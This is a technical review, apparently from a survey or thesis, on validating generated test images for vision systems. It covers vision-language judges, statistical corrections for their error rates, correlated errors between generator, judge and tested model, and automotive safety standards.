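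Captions did little to improve texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one classifier on depth maps, which keep shapes but no surface detail, and another that uses only 9 × 9 pixel patches and so can't use overall shape. The gap between generated and real training images was much smaller for shape than for texture, and smaller for coarse detail than for fine detail. Two systems can therefore get different scores on generated images just because one relies more on texture.

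Part of the loss of fine detail comes from the autoencoder that turns images into latents and back. To isolate it, they passed the ImageNet photographs through three autoencoders without any diffusion, trained on the results and tested on photographs:

| Autoencoder | All detail | Fine detail only | Coarse detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
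| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The autoencoder lowered the classifier's score by about 14 points when the classifier had only fine detail to use, but by at most 3.3 points otherwise. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the autoencoder accounts for 2.5 of the 27.5 points lost between photographs and generated images. Most of the rest must come from the diffusion model and the prompts.

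Paired edits keep much of the variety of the original photographs, so they should suffer less from these problems than images made from text alone, but they can still hide a failure. Suppose regeneration makes the objects more typical and raises a classifier's accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent, and adding snow then lowers it to 86. A tester who compares the snowy images with the original photographs sees a drop of 4 points, while the drop from the regenerated images is 8.

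## Vision-language models as judges of validity and labels

Regeneration and other controls can show how much a generator contributes to a drop in accuracy, but each test image still has to match its label. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) reports 148,314 candidate failures from one configuration of its test method. If two raters each spent ten seconds on every candidate, they would need more than 800 hours in total.

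A vision-language model (VLM) is much cheaper. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used VLMs to judge videos of simulated robot arms, for about $0.03 per video and in about seven seconds each. A VLM also accepts questions in ordinary language, such as whether the traffic light is still red, whereas a segmentation network recognises only the categories in its training labels.

The judge can err by accepting an image that is invalid or has a changed label (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a good one (a false rejection). Sensitivity is the share of good images that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad images that it rejects.

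### How the question affects the answer

The simplest check is to ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about whether the expected content is present. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows how misleading the answers can be. The study edited pictures of familiar subjects, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg, then asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Every model answered correctly for the original pictures, but average accuracy on the edited ones was 25.11 per cent. When asked for a number instead, the models counted correctly in only 17.05 per cent of cases and gave the usual number in about three quarters.

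A judge with this bias would probably accept a puma that the generator had mistakenly given an extra leg. If the tester wanted five legs, the same judge would reject a correct image.

Small changes of wording may not remove the bias. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared "How many legs does this animal have?" with "Count the legs of this animal." A small model, Qwen-3B, kept its original answer after the edit in 131 of the 138 cases it had initially got right with the first wording, and in 120 of 132 with the second. In *CounterCount* (2026), accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6 per cent on ordinary images to 49.5 per cent on edited ones, while people remained close to perfect. The models relied more on the image when the prompt warned that the count might be unusual or when they could reason before answering.

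Counts are also hard for generators. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 images with an edited count (36 per cent) passed the study's checks, compared with about 90 per cent of those with an edited colour or shape. A tester who changes the number of objects therefore has the greatest need for a judge to catch faulty images, but the judge is least reliable on counts.

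Asking the judge to name the class avoids suggesting the answer, as it does with human raters. But the judge may answer "dog" when the label is a particular breed, so the tester needs a rule for matching names. A judge that can't distinguish similar breeds will also reject good images.

For paired edits, the tester can show the judge both the original and the edited image, so that it can notice a missing pedestrian even if the prompt never mentioned her. A judge that also receives the edit instruction may report the requested change without finding it in the picture. *XPlainVerse* (2026) first lists the visible differences between the images, then compares this list with the request and penalises unrelated changes. If the judge doesn't see the request during the first step, the wording can't suggest the answer. Even then, the judge may miss small faults. *NoHumansRequired* (2025) found Gemini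 2.5 Pro unreliable for subtle editing flaws and instead fine-tuned a smaller model on human preferences.

A realism score has no natural pass mark, and the prompt can change how strict the judge is. *Image Diffusion Preview with Consistency Solver* (2025) told its judge to act as a "very picky user" and approve only perfect matches, which should reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses the probabilities of the possible answers instead of the answer itself, so the tester can choose the threshold. This works only if the probabilities vary usefully. In VISOR, GPT-4.1's average confidence in its success-or-failure verdicts was at least 0.979 for every task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was almost exactly 1, although both made many errors.

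Comparing human and model judges also requires giving both the same information. *VETO* (2026), which measures how well image protection prevents editing, had people rate 9,000 edited images. They saw the images and the instruction, while the model also received written descriptions of the original and the intended result. For one of the two image editors, people accepted more edits than the model did, and the extra text may explain some of the difference.

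### The oracle in VLTest

VLTest, by Duan and colleagues, tests VLMs that answer questions about images or decide whether a text fits an image. It can change the image, the text or both. The altered images come from a VQGAN, which represents an image as a grid of entries from a fixed list, but the oracle would work the same way with a diffusion model.

In one example, a photograph shows brown doughnuts, the question asks for their colour, and the known answer is "brown". VLTest changes the shading and rephrases the question, and the system under test answers "yellow". The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, then checks the case in two separate calls.

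In the first call, the judge receives the original image and question, the known answer, and the altered image and question. It returns one of four verdicts:

- **Preserved:** the new input is valid and the known answer still applies.
- **Changed:** the correct answer is now different.
- **Invalid:** the input no longer makes sense for the task.
- **Abstain:** the judge can't decide.

The judge doesn't receive the system's answer in this call, so "yellow" can't influence its verdict on the doughnuts. The second call adds that answer, and the judge returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The second call is needed because an answer that differs from the known one may be a synonym for it.

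A candidate becomes a confirmed failure only if the correct answer is judged "preserved" and the system's answer "incorrect". The oracle confirmed 81.7 per cent of the 148,314 candidates. In 14.8 per cent the correct answer had changed, in 2.1 per cent the input was invalid or the judge abstained, and in 1.4 per cent the system's answer was acceptable. When only the image had changed, the oracle confirmed 86.3 to 91.6 per cent of candidates, depending on task and system.

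VLTest also looks for failures that occur only when the image and the text change together. For these, the judge must find that the system answered correctly after each change alone. The combination needs a separate check because in 8.3 per cent of the 110,152 joint candidates, the two changes together altered the correct answer although neither did alone.

The two calls sometimes contradict each other. If the known answer still applies and the system gave that answer, the second verdict should be "correct". In 2.8 per cent of joint candidates, the judge instead returned "incorrect" for at least one of the inputs with a single change. VLTest keeps the second verdict and doesn't count the candidate as a joint failure, which may exclude real failures but can't add false ones.

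People agreed with 85 to 90 per cent of the rejections they checked in this group. This suggests that the first call was usually wrong, because a rejection is right only if some input was unsuitable, for example because its correct answer had changed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that giving the judge the known answer may bias it towards "preserved".

To measure the oracle's errors, nine graduate students labelled samples without seeing its verdicts. Two students judged each case, and a third settled disagreements. Like the judge, they decided on the correct answer before seeing the system's output. Agreement between the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.82 for the first check and 0.88 for the second. For failures caused by changes to the image alone, the students agreed with the oracle in 37 of 40 cases for matching images to captions, 35 of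 40 for visual reasoning and 37 of 40 for answering questions.

These figures measure precision, the share of confirmed failures that are real. They don't show how many bad candidates the oracle catches. For joint candidates, precision averages about 93 per cent across the tasks, and people agreed with roughly 90 per cent of the rejections. If the samples are representative, 1,000 joint candidates divide approximately as follows:

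| | People confirm the failure | People reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle confirms the failure | 718 | 57 |
| Oracle rejects it | 23 | 202 |

The oracle therefore confirms 97 per cent of the real failures but rejects only 202 of the 259 others, a specificity of about 0.78. Its precision is still high because most candidates were real failures. The oracle would have lower precision with a generator that changes labels more often.

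### Agreement between judges and people

High overall agreement with people can hide a judge's failure to reject bad images. If 90 per cent of the images are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90 per cent of the time. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50 per cent for such a judge.

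*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) gives enough detail to separate false acceptances from false rejections. Its automatic grader assessed whether each of 66 generated images fulfilled its task, and agreed with people on 90.9 per cent of them. It accepted 29 of the 31 images that people considered correct and 4 of the 35 that they considered wrong. The false acceptance rate is 11 per cent, but with only 35 wrong images, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 per cent.

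In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a trained rater and VLM filters both scored generated images from 1 to 10. They disagreed on whether to keep an image in 14.11 per cent of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.778. Agreement was lower in work described by Song and colleagues, where VLM judges evaluating driving scenarios agreed with people only about 70 per cent of the time.

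VISOR shows how much error rates can differ between judges given the same prompt. Saurabh and colleagues used 1,032 videos from a robot simulator, half showing a successful attempt and half a failed one. Because the halves are equal, the false acceptance rate is $R(1-P)/P$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The table shows the resulting error rates.

| Task | GPT-4.1, failures accepted | GPT-4.1, successes rejected | Gemini 2.5 Flash, failures accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash, successes rejected |
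|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in a container | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put an object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

These rates come from videos of robots, so they don't apply to edited photographs. But they show that a tester can't assume error rates measured on one task will apply to another. In a pilot with 24 videos, four open models accepted all of them, which gives the models perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

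People don't always agree on which images are valid. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026), people found 60.2 to 75.9 per cent of the generated tests interpretable, depending on the model under test, but their agreement was low (kappa of 0.2). Human labels this uncertain are a poor basis for measuring a judge's error rate.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

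If a tester knows both of the judge's error rates, the share of images it accepts gives an estimate of the share that are really good. Let $\theta$ be the true share, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge accepts a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

in which the first term counts good images and the second counts false acceptances. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

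Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 candidate failures, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of good images is $(0.80+0.70-1)/(0.95+0.70-1) = 0.50/0.65$, or about 77 per cent. The judge therefore accepts 731 of the 769 good images and 69 of the 231 bad ones. The correction doesn't identify those 69, so a developer who wants to act on an individual failure still has to inspect the image.

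With these error rates, the uncorrected accepted share overestimates the true share when the true share is below 86 per cent and underestimates it above that. Apart from sampling error, the accepted share should lie between 30 and 95 per cent. A result well outside this range means that the assumed error rates are wrong.

The corrected share also has a larger margin of error, because the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from images that people have labelled. If $n$ is the number of images the judge evaluates, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad images in the human-labelled sample, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

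$$\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right)$$

If people label 200 randomly chosen candidate failures and the judge then evaluates 1,000 others, the estimate of 77 per cent has a margin of about 7 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points. In this example, adding the judge makes the estimate less precise, although the judge is still useful for sorting the images.

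Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that PPI++, another method, is more stable. PPI++ starts with the share of good images in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for the new and labelled images. In the example above, the best adjustment would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

The denominator of the correction, $q_1+q_0-1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. GPT-4.1 has a $J$ of about 0.2 on the robot task of moving one object near another, so a 2-point error in the accepted share would become a 10-point error in the corrected share. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ and treating every estimate with caution when $J$ is low.

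### Why the error rates must come from candidate failures

Lee and colleagues show that measurements of the judge's errors can be reused to correct its results when the share of good images changes, provided that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They are unlikely to stay the same for candidate failures, because the system under test in effect selects images that are difficult or defective.

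*DatBench* (2026) used a VLM judge to check 693 chart questions from existing benchmarks that every tested model had answered incorrectly. The judge found that 48 per cent were ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution.

A judge may easily reject a blank or garbled image in an average sample but accept a candidate failure in which a cyclist has become a pedestrian. Suppose its specificity is 0.90 on average images but 0.70 on candidate failures. Using 0.90 in the example above would put the true share at 82 per cent instead of 77. Sensitivity can change too, since some good images are candidate failures because their objects are hard to recognise. If sensitivity were 0.85 instead of 0.95, with specificity still at 0.70, the true share would be 91 per cent. The tester therefore has to measure both rates on a random sample of candidate failures.

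Testing a judge on planted faults can expose its weaknesses before people label anything. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) used 780 sham images to estimate its judges' false-alarm rate, then checked whether the judges noticed blurred images and edits that the researchers had partly reversed. However, a planted blur may be easier to detect than the faults a generator produces.

An evaluator's error rates on images from one generator may not apply to images from another. *DefaultShift* (2026) checked its automatic evaluator on images from a reference text-to-image model and two faster versions of it. The evaluator's accuracy for colour was 93.3 per cent on the reference model's images and 89.5 and 90.7 per cent on those from the faster versions. The study found no evidence of a decline, but the confidence interval for the difference between 93.3 and 89.5 per cent extends to 12 points.

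Fiedler shows how reused error rates can distort a comparison, using answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one language model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models reversed their order, and the confidence interval excluded the correct result. The same could happen when a tester compares two image generators.

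### Abstentions and additional judges

Letting a judge abstain keeps uncertain images out of both the accepted and rejected groups. VLTest never confirms a failure if the judge abstains on it. Weissl and colleagues gave human raters a similar option, "Unsure", and reported the frequency of that answer as an ambiguity score.

Abstentions can also make a judge look better than it is. In *DefaultShift*, clear colour labels covered 87 per cent of 300 images, and the evaluator was right on 91.2 per cent of these. Counting the remaining images as errors lowers its accuracy to 79.3 per cent. A tester who reports only the first accuracy leaves out the images hardest to judge. Testers could send these images to human raters, who would then spend their time on the uncertain cases.

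A second judge, like an additional human rater, helps less when both tend to make mistakes on the same images. If two judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, made independent mistakes, requiring both to accept an image would raise $J$ from 0.65 to 0.81. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* required approval from both Gemini 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and concluded that the second judge added little evidence about whether an image followed its edit instruction. Wang and colleagues' realism judges often disagreed about individual images but ranked the types of image in the same order.

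*OmniTaskonomy* (2026) used a majority vote of three VLMs from different companies to label which ability each test question required. Among the questions on which at least two VLMs agreed, all three agreed on 93.3 per cent. Human reviewers audited only questions from this group, which were probably the easier ones, and accepted the label in 94.5 per cent of 400 judgements. The labels don't concern the validity of generated images.

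Asking the same judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking a second judge. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores each generated image five times to allow for random variation in the judge's answers. But in VISOR, precision and recall barely changed over ten runs, so averaging the runs would have left most of the errors in place.

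## Testing learned models with learned generators and learned judges

A fully automatic test can use a diffusion model to make the images and a vision-language model to judge them. According to the circularity argument, such a test deserves little trust because both models and the system under test learned from data and may have the same gaps.

The argument combines three separate claims. A generator can't show what its training data lacked. The generator, the judge and the system being tested may share data or components and so fail on the same images. A tester who selects images by a judge's score tends to select images the judge scored wrongly.

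### Gaps in the generator's training data

A generator can't draw a road sign that came into use after its training, but it can combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. A combination missing from the training data therefore matters less than a missing element. Metzen and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to draw rare combinations of car, colour and background just by naming them in the prompt.

When testing a system, it matters whether the generator has learned from more than the system has. A text-to-image model trained on a large part of the web has learned from many scenes that ImageNet lacks, so it can expose gaps in an ImageNet classifier. This question matters more when developers fine-tune the generator on the system's own training images, as Mozumder and colleagues did for their written requirements.

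A generator trained on few images of headlights on a wet road may draw the wrong reflections, and testers may miss this gap because the result can still look plausible. Repeating the test with another generator helps only if the second one has different gaps. A tester can find the more obvious gaps by listing hazards from accident reports and checking whether the generator can draw each one, but this covers only recorded hazards.

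### Shared components

The generator, the judge and the model under test can all use the same encoder, CLIP. Several versions of Stable Diffusion process the prompt with CLIP's text encoder, many testers filter the generated images by CLIP similarity, and vision-language models such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes robot controllers that use CLIP or a similar encoder, SigLIP, to connect instructions with objects.

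*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) examines whether CLIP's weaknesses carry over to image generators. Its program, MultiMon, searches a collection of captions for pairs that CLIP's text encoder represents almost identically but a separate language model scores as different in meaning. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs and writes new pairs that fit them.

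MultiMon found 14 patterns in CLIP's failures, including ignored negations, numbers and spatial relations. Tong and colleagues gave 100 of the new prompt pairs to four image generators, and in 80 of them at least one prompt produced a wrong picture. The figure was about 20 for pairs that GPT-4 wrote without starting from CLIP's failures. If a tester asks such a generator for a crossing without pedestrians, it may draw them anyway, and a CLIP filter that also ignores "without" may accept the picture.

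Replacing CLIP doesn't remove the problem. About 70 per cent of the 27 prompts that the paper uses to illustrate failures also failed on DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. Because these prompts were illustrations, the rate for typical MultiMon prompts is probably lower. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data of different encoders may have the same gaps.

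*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found a similar link for images. Its test used 150 pairs of pictures that CLIP represents almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, clearly separates. People correctly answered 95.7 per cent of simple questions about the differences, such as which way a dog is facing. Most of the vision-language models tested did worse than random guessing.

The study sorted the questions into nine types of visual detail. Across these types, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder, correlated with CLIP's scores at more than 0.7. With only nine types, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The models also date from 2023, so current judges may do better. But larger versions of CLIP improved on only two types, which suggests scale alone doesn't fix these weaknesses.

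### How many failures a judge can hide

Suppose the system and the judge are each wrong on a share $p$ of the images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the share of the system's failures on which the judge is also wrong, $p + \rho(1-p)$. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the system, the test misses the failure. The table shows the results when both have an error rate of 5 per cent.

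| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system wrong (failure found) | 4.75% | 2.4% |
| Both wrong (failure hidden) | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Only the judge wrong (false alarm) | 4.75% | 2.4% |
| Both right | 90.25% | 92.6% |

With independent errors, the judge hides 5 per cent of the system's failures. With a correlation of 0.5, it hides just over half.

If people check only the flagged images, they won't detect the correlation, because half of those images are real failures in both columns. The apparent failure rate in the second column is also misleading, since it is 4.75 per cent, close to the true 5 per cent, only because the false alarms nearly offset the hidden failures. To detect the correlation, people have to check images that passed. A random sample of 500 passes should contain one or two hidden failures if the errors are independent, and about 14 if the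 correlation is 0.5.

The model is based on the assumption that when the system and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. That is always true of a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is present. With many classes, the system might call a minivan a snowplow while the judge calls it a truck, and the image still counts as a failure because the answers differ. If only 60 per cent of the joint errors match, the judge misses 32 per cent of the failures at a correlation of 0.5, instead of 52 per cent.

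### Why independently built systems fail together

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The method is very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do by running a million test inputs through 27 programs that students had written independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

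Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$, two independently written programs both fail with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The probability that two models both fail on an image is greater than the product of their failure rates whenever difficulty varies in the same way for both. Suppose a vision model has a 41 per cent chance of failing on the hardest tenth of the images and a 1 per cent chance on the rest, for an overall error rate of 5 per cent. Two such models both fail on 1.69 per cent of the images, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected from independent errors. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3, although the models share no data or components. Using a judge from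 a different company is therefore unlikely to eliminate the correlation.

### Measured correlations between vision models

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often vision models and people make errors on the same images. They used Cohen's kappa, counting two observers as agreeing when both were right or both were wrong. If the two error rates are equal, kappa equals $\rho$ in the model above.

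The study compared convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with each other and with people. Its images included line drawings and "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The last column of the table converts kappa into the share of one observer's failures that another would miss when judging it, assuming that both had an error rate of 5 per cent and gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong.

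| Pair | Images | Kappa | Failures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | Line drawings | 0.79 | 80% |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | Cue conflict | 0.71 | 73% |
| Two people | Cue conflict | 0.33 | 36% |
| ResNet-50 and a person | Cue conflict | 0.07 | 11% |

The conversion is rough because error rates on such unusual images are far above 5 per cent, and the correlation may differ on ordinary photographs. Still, the highest value came from two networks of different design and depth, so a different architecture does not guarantee independence.

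Using different training data reduces shared errors more than using different types of network. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) trained one type of network on ImageNet and again on a version with altered textures. These two copies shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on ImageNet. Changing only the training method seems to matter less. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), networks trained without labels failed on the same images as networks trained with them.

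In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared 82 models and found that the more their training differed, the less correlated their errors were. A ResNet-50 was 76.5 per cent accurate, and ALIGN, which was trained on different data with a different objective, was 75.5 per cent accurate. Combined, they reached 83.4 per cent. If the combination is right only when at least one of the models is, both were wrong on at most about 16.6 per cent of the images, so the correlation between their errors was at most about 0.6. A version of CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature.

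*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that errors in a large pre-trained model carry over to models fine-tuned from it. A judge is therefore poorly suited to testing a system that shares its base model.

Adding judges has limited benefit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine language-model judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula for the effective number of votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, this implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges.

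A diffusion model can also be the judge. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that Imagen and Stable Diffusion, when used to classify images, made errors more like people's than ordinary classifiers did. Such a judge may share fewer errors with the system under test, but it probably shares more with the generator. Even human raters aren't fully independent of the system. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between such models and people.

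None of these studies measured the correlation between a vision-language judge and the detector or classifier it judged. A tester has to estimate this correlation from a random sample of human-labelled images.

### Selecting images by a judge's score

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an image's true quality and the judge's error, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. A tester generates 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, its score is about 3.5 above the mean, but half of that, about 1.8, is the judge's error. Choosing from 10,000 images increases this error to about 2.7. The selected images are better than average, but the judge overrates them more as the search gets larger.

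A search for failures also favours images whose true label has changed, and it reports false failures when the judge wrongly accepts these images. The same test can also miss real failures because of correlated errors.

Training on a judge's scores can have the same effect. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes that developers use vision-language evaluators to provide training rewards, and finds that these evaluators sometimes mention an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Training a generator on such scores would not penalize the error.

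The tester can check the selected images with a second judge that took no part in the selection. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, its scores are right on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge still overrates the best of 100 images by about 0.9. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors specific to each judge but not those they all share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* explains.

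### Confirming failures outside the circle

Testers can check a failure without relying on any of the three models. They can inspect the image themselves, look for a similar photograph or recreate the scene, as Wang and colleagues did when they chalked patterns onto a closed road. If the failure recurs in the photograph or the recreated scene, the system has a fault, regardless of how the tester found it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate text, similarly recommends verifying automatic repairs with an instrument outside the loop.

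Circularity is a greater threat to claims of safety, because they depend on finding no failures. If a judge that catches every failure detects none in 3,000 independent generated images, the system's failure rate on such images is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit rises to 0.2 per cent.

This limit applies only to scenes the generator can produce. Suppose these scenes make up 99 per cent of what a car encounters on the road, and the tester knows nothing about the other 1 per cent. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 1.2 per cent, and generating more images would barely reduce this figure.

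### What a known edit adds

With a paired edit, the expected answer comes from the label that people gave the original photograph, so the judge only has to check whether the edit preserved that label. Sometimes the tester doesn't need a judge. For example, if a program repaints the background and then pastes a pedestrian's original pixels back, the pedestrian is certainly still in the picture.

When fog or darkness covers the whole frame, the tester needs to check that the people and objects in it are still visible, but this check can hide failures if the judge and the detector miss the same things. Suppose the generator darkens a street until a woman is only faintly visible, and the detector misses her. If the judge misses her too, it rejects the image as if the edit had removed her, and the test discards a real failure. People should therefore check a sample of the rejected images as well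 as the accepted ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

People can't label every image in a large test set, but a small number of labels can correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the model supplying the predictions. *PERRY* (2025) gives the estimator as

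$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

To estimate a system's failure rate, let $f(X)$ be 1 if the judge considers the system's output wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be people's verdict, coded the same way. The average of $f(X)$ over $N$ images that people haven't labelled is the system's failure rate according to the judge. Comparing $f(X)$ with $Y$ on $n$ labelled images shows how much the judge's verdicts differ from people's.

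Suppose the judge flags 25 per cent of 20,000 generated images as failures. People then label 500 others, chosen at random from the same source, and find 150 failures. The judge flags 114 of these, misses 36 and raises 6 false alarms. The correction is $(36-6)/500$, or 6 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 31 per cent.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 points for the human labels alone. People would have to label more than 1,200 images to match this precision without the judge. The judge alone would give a margin of 0.6 points, but its estimate of 25 per cent would be wrong.

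The estimate remains valid even if the judge and the system make the same errors, but the judge then improves precision less. In the example where each has an error rate of 5 per cent, the basic estimator is slightly less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the judge. With the best weight and a very large number of unlabelled images, 1,000 human labels plus the judge are as informative as about 1,810 human labels alone if the judge's and system's errors are independent, and about 1,270 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

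This corrects for the judge's errors but not the generator's, so the 31 per cent applies only to generated images. The same formula could correct for the generator's errors if the tester had real photographs of some of the scenes. $f(X)$ would then record whether the system fails on the generated version of scene $X$, and $Y$ whether it fails on the photograph. The photographed scenes would have to be a random sample of those in the large test set.

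### Supplementing a small real test set

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) presents 3S Testing, which trains a generator on the real test set, then generates many more examples of a small group within it. Although the generator adds no new information, it can apply relationships learned from the whole test set to the small group, which may reduce random error.

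They tried this only on tables of medical, financial and personal data, not on images. The main generator was CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables. On census data about income, they estimated a model's accuracy for groups defined by two features, such as young women. These estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with generated data and 20.3 with the real test set.

Another experiment estimated how models trained on data from American prostate cancer patients would perform on British patients. The researchers gave the generator the distribution of a few features among the British patients, and it generated the remaining features from relationships in the American data. The estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 for estimates from the unchanged American test data.

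The method depends heavily on the generator. In a comparison of three generators on the census data, CTGAN's estimate for a racial group that made up 9 per cent of the data was off by 17.6 points. The test set had about 2,100 people, roughly 190 of them in this group, and an estimate made by counting the model's errors on those 190 would have had a standard error of at most 3.6 points. The other two generators were off by 16 to 38 points for every group.

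To estimate the uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and compare their results. But all the generators learn from the same data, so their results can all be wrong in the same way. When a group had fewer than ten real examples, the uncertainty intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers recommend collecting more data in such cases.

Applying the method to images would be harder because a photograph has to show features such as age or race, which a table lists in columns that the generator can use directly. The generator also produces the label for each new example, and a mistake there would give an image the wrong label.

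### When the real images do not exist

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a pedestrian detector works in falling volcanic ash, but nobody has filmed a street in those conditions. People can confirm that a pedestrian is visible in a generated image, and a known edit can establish where she is, but neither check can show that real ash would look like this to the car's camera. If the detector fails on the image, the failure is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the detector would fail on the road. A pass is only weak evidence that it would work in real ash.

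Prediction-powered inference can still correct the judge's errors, since people can label the generated images, but not the generator's, because there are no photographs for the second sum. 3S Testing also fails here unless the relationships it learned in other conditions hold in ash, and the tester has no data to check whether they do.

The tester could take some real photographs by releasing artificial ash on a test track. Thirty photographed scenes would be enough for a rough first correction. If the detector's result differed between the photograph and the generated version in 20 per cent of the scenes, the correction's standard error would be about 8 percentage points.

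## What safety standards ask of synthetic test data

A carmaker that submits test results on generated images as evidence of safety has to convince an outside assessor. The assessor works from ISO standards and the UN regulations that govern whether a vehicle can be sold. Neither ISO nor the UN appears to have set a specific test for diffusion models, but their general rules on data, software tools and simulation still apply to an image generator.

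### Standards for the vehicle and its data

The ISO 26262 series deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a detector without any fault can still miss a pedestrian in fog because it doesn't perform well enough. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind. It is still the current edition, although ISO marked it for revision in October 2025 and has started work on a successor.

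ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. ISO (2022) lists simulation and the deliberate injection of triggering conditions as examples of verification. Adding fog to a photograph fits that description, although the introduction doesn't mention generated images. The manufacturer also needs an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres.

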